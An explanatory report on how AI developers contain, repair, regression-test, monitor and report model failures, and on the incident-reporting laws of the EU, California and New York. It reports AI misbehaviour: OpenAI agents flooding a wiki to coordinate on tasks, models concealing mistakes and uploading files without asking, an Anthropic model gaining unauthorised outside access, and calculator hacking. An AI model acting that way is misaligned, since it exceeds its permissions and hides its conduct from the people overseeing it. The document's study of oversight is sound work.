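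In the same study, engineers fixed the code in only 7.6% of incidents. They used improvised fixes in 22.4% and rollbacks in 15.2%, while 19.7% cleared up without intervention. In one case, a user had bypassed an image model's limit on batch sizes, so engineers blocked that user and began enforcing the limit for everyone. Generative AI incidents took longer to bring under control than those in other cloud services (1.12 of the study's time units, compared with 0.65). These figures are a weak guide to how companies handle harmful answers, because only 14.5% of the AI incidents involved bad output. Most of the rest were slow services or failed deployments.

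### An earlier list of corrections

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) adapts incident response from computer security to the most advanced AI models. It lists five kinds of correction: restricting particular users, limiting how often people can use a model, removing capabilities or features, banning certain uses, and shutting the model down. They range from capping prompts per hour to cutting power to the servers. A developer can combine them, for example by keeping a model available to emergency services while everyone else loses access.

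O'Brien and colleagues focused mainly on catastrophes, such as a model helping someone start a pandemic. Their table has no separate entries for system prompt changes or ordinary rollbacks, although companies now use both for everyday failures.

In December 2024, Tech Policy Press (2024) judged that the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI still lacked detailed plans for incidents after release. Companies have since publicly used several of the tools that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. X, for example, restricted Grok's image editing. OpenAI and Z.ai have also described internal response plans. It is harder to find developers that have followed the proposals to set thresholds for each correction in advance and to agree with business customers that the developer may restrict a model in an emergency. OpenAI's published framework, for instance, gives no failure rate that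 would trigger a rollback.

### A repair at the source: OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is one of the most detailed public accounts of fixing a fault through training, though the fault was mostly harmless. It explains why OpenAI's models kept mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, which did not seem alarming at the time. These mentions became more common with GPT-5.4, and staff investigated again.

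OpenAI found that 66.7% of the goblin mentions came from responses in the "Nerdy" personality, an optional style that accounted for 2.5% of all responses, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the others. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that staff checked, this signal scored answers with creature words higher than answers without them. The habit then spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting. OpenAI believes that reusing the model's own answers as training examples reinforced it.

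OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which could not remove the third of goblin mentions that came from elsewhere. OpenAI also deleted the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the mentions returned. OpenAI then used the standing instructions for its coding tool, Codex, to tell the model not to mention goblins.

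OpenAI gives no figures for a model trained entirely after the repair, so it is unclear how well the repair worked. The delay would matter much more if the behavior were dangerous. The developer would have to choose between restarting an expensive training run and relying on an instruction that addresses the behavior but not its cause.

Retraining can also damage abilities that nobody meant to change. *ReCatcher* (2025), which compares versions of code-writing models, found that the data used for further training could introduce syntax errors. GPT-4o was also worse than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at handling missing import statements, which load outside code. These models are out of date, but a team that retrains a current one still needs to test much more than the behaviour it meant to fix.

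### How long to watch a repair

Passing one replay is weak evidence that a fix worked, because a chatbot that still fails 6% of the time will pass 94% of the time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) notes that the field has no widely accepted standard for when tests of an AI agent are sufficient.

Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage, with continued testing and monitoring under varied conditions. After its 2026 quality problems, Anthropic similarly promised "soak periods" for any change that might make Claude less capable, so that the change runs for a while before wider release.

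The length of the check depends on the failure rate the team wants to rule out. By the rule of three, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1% after about 3,000 trials in which the failure could have happened but didn't. The time this takes depends on how many of the pharmacy's 50,000 weekly questions the fault could affect.

| Questions affected | Number a week | Time to reach 3,000 |
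|---|---|---|
| All of them | 50,000 | 10 hours |
| Those in Spanish (5%) | 2,500 | 8 days |
| Those with one particular wording (1%) | 500 | 6 weeks |

A person or a program also has to score every trial. If an AI judge catches only half of the failures, the team needs about 6,000 trials in which the judge flags nothing. If failures cluster, it may need two or three times as many. If the emergency filter is still sending painkiller questions to a pharmacist, live traffic provides no evidence about the chatbot. Staff first have to replay questions behind the filter, then lift the filter gradually.

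The team doesn't have to start again after a single failure, but it should decide how many failures to allow before testing begins. About 4,750 trials with no more than one failure give the same assurance as 3,000 with none. The team must not restart the count after each failure until it gets a clean run. At a true failure rate of 0.1%, each attempt has a 5% chance of reaching 3,000 trials without a failure, so 14 attempts give the team about an even chance of passing a system that should fail.

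A rate of 0.1% may still be too high. It would allow up to 50 wrong answers a week, or, by the invented figures used earlier, about one serious bleed every four years instead of 16 a year. A pharmacist rather than a statistician should decide whether that is acceptable.

The evidence also goes out of date. In their work on AI reliability, Pan and colleagues argue that test results hold only for the configuration that produced them, and that changing the model, its documents or its tools may invalidate them. A pharmacy whose supplier updates the model every month could never monitor one version for six weeks. It can replay saved questions instead, since 3,000 replays might take an afternoon, but it still needs live monitoring to catch questions that nobody thought to save.

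### Turning an incident into a lasting test

A regression is a fault that a change introduces or brings back. A regression test checks for one, and staff rerun it after every change. A postmortem provides most of what such a test needs: the input that failed, the conditions at the time and what should have happened.

The pharmacy could build its test in five steps:

1. Save the failing conversation with the model version, system prompt and documents.
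2. Define a pass, for example that the answer warns against the combination.
3. Add related cases, such as other wordings, other languages and other pairs of medicines.
4. Add safe questions that the chatbot must still answer, in case the repair has made it refuse everything.
5. Run the test on the faulty version, which should fail, and on the repaired one, which should pass.

The related cases matter because one question can pass or fail by luck. *CASPER* (2026) cites earlier work that recommends tracking regressions over groups of similar cases, since a single case is too erratic and an overall average hides too much. If the pharmacy runs 200 replays after each change, it will almost certainly notice if the 6% failure rate returns. If the failure returns at a rate of only 0.5%, the pharmacy will miss it about 37% of the time.

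*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends a fixed set of tests that covers previously observed failures. The tests would run automatically whenever the model, the prompts, the retrieval method or a large part of the documents changed. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI likewise added tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

Agent failures are harder to turn into tests because a failure may depend on a long chain of model and tool calls that rarely happens the same way twice. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) deals with this by recording the input and output of every call. The test then replays the calls before the repaired part, and runs that part and everything after it live. In one example, a user wanted a trade worth about $1,000, but the agent read the figure as a number of shares and sold 1,000 of them, worth about $190,000. The test sends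 the recorded order to the new version of the trading tool, which should refuse it.

The method gave the right result for all six incidents in the study, but Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, repairs and tests together and used simulated models. They also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools to check whether the tests would detect them. The tests detected 51. Another 110 were undetectable with these recordings, because each recording covers only one input. None of the alterations the tests missed let the original bad action through. The method can check a safeguard around a model with few resources, but it can't show whether the model still makes the mistake, because the mistake is replayed from the recording.

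When an AI model writes a team's tests, it may treat faulty behaviour as correct and write a test that requires the fault. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) put artificial faults into software changes and found that, for 8.4% to 16.9% of them, the generated tests required the faulty behaviour. An engineer who later repairs such a fault will see the test fail and may think the repair is wrong. Teams should also run their tests on the system that customers use, because, as *Repairs for Whom?* (2026) cautions, a repair that works with a stronger model can fail on the deployed one.

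The measure used to check a repair needs to be chosen with the same care. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a team that ties each repair to a number that has to improve. One repair made an agent ask for clarification before writing a report from a very short request. The team tied it to the failure rate on prompts of one to five characters, which was 7.3% at the time. The team had also considered the share of users who came back within a week, but this was 79.1% after a failure and 60.4% otherwise, apparently because people returned to redo the failed task. Judging repairs by this return rate would therefore have rewarded failure. Once the team excluded the repeated tasks, the rate was no longer higher after a failure.

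### Tracking whether a failure comes back

Reliability engineers record failures and repairs in a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, or FRACAS. Each failure gets an entry with its cause, the corrective action and the evidence that the action worked. The entry stays open until that evidence exists, and staff reopen it if the failure returns.

Pan and colleagues propose using FRACAS for AI, with retraining, a new policy or a stricter safeguard counting as the corrective action. To compare failure rates before and after a repair, the team also needs to record exposure. A simple version of their statistical model is:

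expected failures = exposure × e^(α + βz)

Here z is 0 before the repair and 1 after it, so e^β is the new failure rate divided by the old one. Suppose the pharmacy confirms 60 failures in 20,000 questions before a repair and 30 in 40,000 after it. The count has halved, but the rate has fallen from 0.3% to 0.075%, so e^β is 0.25. Its 95% interval is about 0.16 to 0.39. If the variance of the counts is three times what independent failures would produce, the interval widens to about 0.12 to 0.53, which still indicates a real improvement.

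This comparison works only if staff can recognise the same failure when it returns. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a system that gives each failure a signature based on details such as its error message. The team tests a proposed repair on archived failures and successes, and a person approves it. The system then checks later records for the same signature, and a match can reopen the investigation. Signatures work well for software errors, but a wrong answer about naproxen produces no error message, so the pharmacy would need a classifier or a human reader to match cases.

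The AI Incident Database publicly tracks recurring failures. It records a new event as a "variant" when its causes, harms and system characteristics resemble those of an earlier incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) notes that the database's editors link variants to earlier incidents by hand, and proposes software to suggest the links.

### Little evidence on repeat failures

There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 that regression tests reduce repeat failures in AI systems, though they are standard practice in software and probably help at least a little. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis, whose main purpose is to prevent further incidents, as still "nascent" in AI safety.

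Some of the best field evidence comes from *AgentEval* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026), which tested a system that scores each step of an agent's work. In a four-month pilot with 18 engineers, the system flagged 23 possible regressions before release, of which 8 were genuine, 12 borderline and 3 false alarms. The median time to find a cause fell from 4.2 hours to 22 minutes. After one targeted repair, the error rate in the details passed to tools fell from 27% to 11%. These results suggest such tests catch new faults and help engineers repair them. They don't show how often a repaired failure returned months later, and other changes during the pilot may have contributed to the improvement.

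In *DeepEdu-F* (2026), writing down what went wrong was not enough to prevent similar mistakes. The agent wrote itself a lesson after each failure, but 115 of the 142 confirmed failures (81%) in a run of 500 tasks resembled at least one later failure. The researchers judged resemblance by comparing written descriptions of the errors, so some matches may have had different causes. The agent might also have failed even more often without the lessons.

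Company postmortems also cannot establish whether repairs prevent recurrences. Anthropic's faults in 2026 differed from those in 2025, which could mean that the repairs worked or that a complex product can fail in many ways. A useful report would list every closed incident, the exposure since the repair and the number of recurrences.

### When a company cannot take a model back

All of these repairs work only if the company still controls the model. If it has published the model's weights, the files needed to run it, the company can release a corrected version but cannot make people install it. O'Brien and colleagues thought most of their restrictions could not be enforced for such models. Hosting companies can remove a faulty version from their own services, but private copies will remain.

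Another difficulty is that business customers build products around a model's existing behaviour. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found that 70% of the deployed agents they studied relied on prompting ready-made models without retraining them. These companies can edit a prompt, add a filter or switch to another model, but only the supplier can repair the model itself. That repair may stop prompts from working as well as they did with the old version. O'Brien and colleagues warned that a sudden shutdown could break customers' applications and, in some industries, cost lives. They also expected companies to become less willing to withdraw models as more products depended on them. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days, before many products depended on either.

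OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, and Willison (2025) noted that consumer accounts got no transition period. Some users lost a conversational style they were attached to. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes others who lost a working routine. The next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was available by default to all paying users, and VentureBeat reported that Altman had pledged "plenty of notice" before any future removal. According to Fortune (2025), Altman told reporters that OpenAI had learned "what it means to upgrade a product for hundreds of millions of people" in a single day.

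OpenAI tried again on 29 January 2026, giving users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February (OpenAI, 2026). It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that it had used their feedback to improve the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users protested again (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), but this time OpenAI went ahead.

A company that needed to remove a dangerous model would face the same objections, although OpenAI did not present either withdrawal as a safety measure. Advance notice gives people time to adapt but leaves them exposed to the fault for longer. A reasonable compromise is to switch off the dangerous feature at once and give notice before withdrawing the rest of the model.

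A completed withdrawal may still cover only one product. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that the retired models remain available through the API. The API has a separate timetable, and a different VentureBeat report says OpenAI plans to give developers extended warning before removing a model. Until OpenAI removes GPT-4o from the API, any fault in the model can still reach people through products that other companies have built on it.

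## Reporting incidents to regulators and the public

A company may have to report a failure while its staff are containing and repairing it. The company's own severity scale can have any number of levels, but under a reporting law an event either meets the definition or does not. Someone has to classify the event, often before anyone knows the cause, and the classification affects who hears about it.

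By the end of 2026, the EU, California and New York had passed laws that require developers to report some AI incidents. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with AI-specific reporting duties as of May 2026, although ordinary laws on products such as cars and medical devices also apply when those products use AI.

### Four sets of rules

The EU's AI Act has separate reporting duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its term for the most capable ones. A voluntary code of practice adds exact deadlines for these models. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only frontier models, the most advanced ones. The AI Office in the table is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

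| Rules | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | Who receives the report | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers | Applies on paper, but the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
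| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force; the Commission has had enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Catastrophic harm, some security breaches and some losses of control | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
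| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | New York State | Starts on 1 January 2027 |

None of these rules requires a company to publish its report. Mengesha and colleagues add that reports under the two EU duties go to different bodies, and that nobody has to combine them. Public databases will therefore still depend largely on news coverage.

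The EU postponed only some of the rules that Article 73 depends on. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which reproduces the amended dates, the chapter containing Articles 72 and 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk start on 2 December 2027 for uses on the Act's list, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules. Article 73 probably has no systems to apply to until the first of those dates.

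Even after those dates, many products will be exempt from the rules. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that listed systems already on the market will be subject to the high-risk requirements only if their makers substantially modify them. A hiring tool released in November 2027 could remain exempt for years.

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them after release according to a written plan. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the postponements, dropped the compulsory template for this plan. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules start. Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 nor the code specifies how to analyse the data.

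### When the clock starts

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident. The report is due within 15 days of when the provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of the incident, so a provider could lose some of that time if the deployer doesn't tell it right away. The provider may send an incomplete first report and add the details later.

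The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. Before telling the authorities, it may not alter the system while investigating in a way that could affect a later search for the cause. This could conflict with the advice to contain a failure within an hour. The rule restricts investigations, not emergency repairs, so a quick filter is probably allowed. Staff would still be safer if they first saved the model version, prompts, documents and logs and sent the authorities a short notice.

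New York's 72-hour reporting deadline can start running earlier than California's 15-day deadline. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's deadline also applies when a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, while California's applies only when an incident has definitely occurred. Confirming an AI failure can take days of replays, so the New York rule stops a company from waiting until it is certain. The rule will also produce more false alarms.

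Maximum fines differ greatly between jurisdictions. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones in New York, and $1 million per violation in California. Both states place the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $1 million is 0.2% of that threshold. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be $15 million for a company with $500 million in revenue and $600 million for one with $20 billion.

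### One injury under all four

Suppose that in early 2028 the online pharmacy serves customers in Europe, California and New York, and its chatbot runs on a large developer's model. A customer follows the chatbot's advice to take ibuprofen with naproxen and spends a week in hospital with a stomach bleed.

| Rules | Must anyone report it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | Probably not | A shop's chatbot is unlikely to be on the list of high-risk uses. |
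| Article 55 and the code | Possibly the model's developer | Serious harm to health counts, if the model caused it and the developer hears of it. |
| SB 53 | No | The injury is far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, and a wrong answer is not a loss of control. |
| RAISE Act | No | The reasons are the same as in California. |

Even if the chatbot counted as a medical device, Article 73 would not require the injury to be reported. For medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights law, and injuries fall under the separate medical device rules.

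Whether the model's developer must report the bleed under Article 55 depends on the cause. If the model tends to approve dangerous combinations, the developer may have to report the bleed within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 if the customer dies. If the pharmacy's own page on naproxen left out the warning, the developer could reasonably argue that its model was not at fault. The pharmacy might need a week of replays and ablations to find the cause, and it would then have to tell the developer.

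More injuries might not change the result in the two states. Under California's definition, a catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, but the bleeds would happen one at a time.

### Strange behaviour that harms nobody

A clear injury can fall outside these rules, and odd behaviour that injures no one is even less likely to be covered. Suppose an AI agent hides a mistake from its user, who notices and corrects it. Nobody is hurt and no security system fails, but the same behaviour could be dangerous in an agent that manages a hospital's drug orders.

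California's law comes closest to covering this. Its reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. However, the deception counts only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company can easily argue that a single episode does not.

A high reporting threshold is reasonable because regulators could not read a report on every case. At the rate OpenAI measured for calculator hacking, a service with ten million conversations a day would produce about 3,500 cases daily. Regulators could still read a single report on the pattern, with an estimate of how often it happens.

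The EU's code has the beginnings of a system for near misses. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points out that the AI Act never mentions near misses but the code mentions them three times. Companies that have signed the code must consider near misses when they identify risks, and may have to reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model after one occurs. They do not have to report each near miss to the AI Office. A yearly summary of near misses, with the number of conversations or tasks behind each figure, would give regulators much of the benefit without thousands of separate reports.

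### The wiki incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on outside websites. About 17,000 were on a German wiki for software developers that had received around 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the agents were working on timed web research tasks and used the posts to share answers and coordinate.

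The first post appeared on 24 May, and in June a moderator noticed the activity and started deleting pages. On 21 June, visitors from OpenAI's own network began browsing the wiki as people do. The posts stopped the next day, which suggests that somebody at the company knew about them by then. OpenAI said nothing publicly until 5 September, 75 days after the posts stopped and one day after outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published an account based on the wiki's edit history.

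OpenAI said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from the developer's intentions, as a research question. It usually described such behaviour in research publications, including the system cards that accompany new models. It handled the July breach at Hugging Face as a security incident and, according to SiliconANGLE, disclosed it publicly the next day. The breach was more serious, but its classification also mattered because OpenAI had a routine for disclosing security incidents but no comparable one for misalignment.

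A less flattering explanation is also possible, and both explanations could be partly true. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face breach. A spokesperson said the company's legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

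On 28 May, four days after the agents' first post, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, which has a section on reporting incidents to outside authorities. That section concerns "critical safety incidents", so it was little help with an event the company had classed as research.

The posts did little measurable harm beyond creating work for moderators. But they were a sign of a systemic vulnerability, because agents could write to outside websites for four weeks before the posting stopped. OpenAI's silence caused much of the damage to its reputation.

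### Did OpenAI have to report it?

OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment. The Next Web notes that OpenAI had signed the EU's code, which sets a deadline of five days for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. But The Next Web concludes that OpenAI is still largely right, because a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit any of those categories well.

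The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). The Commission did not disclose when the report arrived or which provision it fell under, so outsiders cannot tell whether a deadline applied or, if one did, whether OpenAI met it.

Hennis, an AI compliance consultant inferring OpenAI's motives from the outside, suggests that the code made it easier to file. The code sensibly states that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing", so a company can report a doubtful case without conceding that it broke a rule.

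OpenAI made a different choice about a security incident called "RubyGems". Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv also notes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before it must be reported. OpenAI may have had good reasons for treating the two cases differently, but the public cannot see the report or the reasoning.

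Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report even the most serious case of the summer, the Hugging Face breach. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it did, but that similar incidents in future may not qualify. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, reports that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies at all.

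### OpenAI's disclosure tracks

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced the process described earlier, in which staff flag misbehaviour by its models for review. Fried and Sabin give the time limits for the process's three tracks.

| Track | Public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Within six business days |
| Minor investigation | Within 12 business days |
| Larger investigation | Later, generally for complex cases that involve third parties |

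OpenAI says the process favours transparency even when the company is unsure how much an incident matters. The company may publish an initial notice before an investigation ends, although security, legal duties or the need to warn affected parties can delay the details.

On the same day, OpenAI disclosed six incidents for the first time, including some in which models concealed mistakes or uploaded files to public websites without asking. The earliest was from October 2025, about 11 months before the disclosure.

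Six business days is fast, but the wiki incident might have taken longer to disclose under this process. If the six days had started when the posts stopped on 22 June, a case that was ready for disclosure would have become public by 30 June. But the posts were on other people's websites and took some effort to trace, so the incident could easily have gone on the slowest track. OpenAI could fix this by requiring a short initial notice within six business days for every case on that track, unless publication would help an attacker.

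Employees can appeal to senior leadership against a decision not to disclose. Senior leaders have the authority to overrule a reluctant team, but they also have the most reason to worry about bad publicity. An appeal to someone outside the company, or at least to the board, would be more convincing.

### What other companies publish

Most accounts from other companies have come out one at a time, after a failure that users had already noticed.

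These accounts are hard to compare because each company chooses its own measure. Anthropic's postmortems give the share of requests affected by one bug, Google's post about AI Overviews gives the share of unique searches with policy violations, and xAI's explanation of Grok's July 2025 failure gives no rate. Microsoft's severity scale and advice help other companies prepare but do not show how often Microsoft's own products fail.

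Public accounts also tend to cover faults that companies have already fixed, because a company can write about these confidently and has less reason to publish faults its models still have. OpenAI's new process could improve on this, since it covers misbehaviour whose significance is still uncertain.

### When the company chooses the label

Voluntary disclosure has an advantage over the reporting laws because other people can read the result. If one developer discloses that its agents have learned to leave messages for each other on public websites, others can search their own logs for the same behaviour. A confidential report to the AI Office helps them only if the Office passes on a warning. Kai Chen of OpenAI told Fried and Sabin that the company hoped its disclosures would inform shared standards and regulations.

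The main disadvantage is that the company decides what counts as an incident. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that, at the end of November 2026, companies decided how, when and what to report, while governments demanded change. A company can call an event a research finding or a minor investigation, and outsiders usually can't check whether the label is right. Outsiders learned about the wiki incident only because the wiki had kept its edit history.

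Voluntary disclosure can also make an open developer look worse than a secretive one. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents and publishes 9, while another has 50 and publishes 5. The first will look less safe to anyone who compares the published lists, although it had a fifth as many incidents. If customers and journalists judge developers this way, both will learn to publish less.

Companies could reduce these problems by publishing how many cases employees flagged, how many went on each track, how many the reviewers rejected and how long each decision took. If staff flagged 200 cases in a year and OpenAI published six, readers would know to ask about the other 194. These figures would reveal few business secrets. Somebody with access to the cases would still have to check whether the reviewers had judged each one correctly.

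### Checks by regulators

According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging that the documents they had disclosed were insufficient. The requests concerned the Hugging Face breach and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

By late November, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety and security practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The question about the number of incidents is particularly useful because, to answer it, a company must explain what it counts as an incident.

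The Commission still depends largely on the companies' answers. Uuk describes an open letter from several campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers, who argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations and to be ready to use its stronger powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. A regulator that can run its own tests could catch a false statement about a model's abilities, but it would have more trouble finding an incident that is recorded only in a company's internal logs.

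### Outside assessors inside the companies

Some outside organisations now have access to those internal systems. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of models before release, but those tests mainly measured what a model could do. The newer arrangements also let assessors study how a company uses and monitors its models.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR studied participating companies' most capable internal models, the models' written reasoning, and information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, so that it does not depend on the timing of product launches. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. In November, OpenAI's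 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements covering four organisations.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's risk report, early 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | Each company approves which non-public information METR may disclose |
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
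| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI | An agreed scope for each organisation | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

Anthropic's other evaluators have less access than METR and more limited rights to publish.

Some redaction is reasonable, because a report might contain customers' data or explain a weakness that attackers could still use. But a company could use a broad definition of "confidential" to remove the most embarrassing finding, and readers would not know what they had missed. An assessor can limit this risk by marking every redaction and giving the general reason for it. The assessor should also state whether any redaction changes the conclusions.

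The companies also choose their assessors and can presumably decline to renew an agreement. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, which removes one conflict of interest, but it relies on developers for access to models and free use of them. An assessor that expects to lose this access over a harsh report may soften the report. Choosing a critic as an assessor at least gives an arrangement some credibility. After the wiki incident, Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce said AI should meet the standards applied to other high-risk scientific research, and two months later Transluce was one of OpenAI's assessors.

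Embedded assessors could check companies' incident labels, if their agreed scope allows it, by reading a random sample of the cases that staff flagged and the company decided not to publish. If they read 50 and agreed with every decision, the rule of three would put the share of wrongly withheld cases below about 6%. For a company with 1,000 unpublished cases, that could still mean up to 60 mistakes, so the assessors would also need to read every case that reviewers had rated as potentially severe. They would need to search the logs separately for incidents that no employee had flagged.
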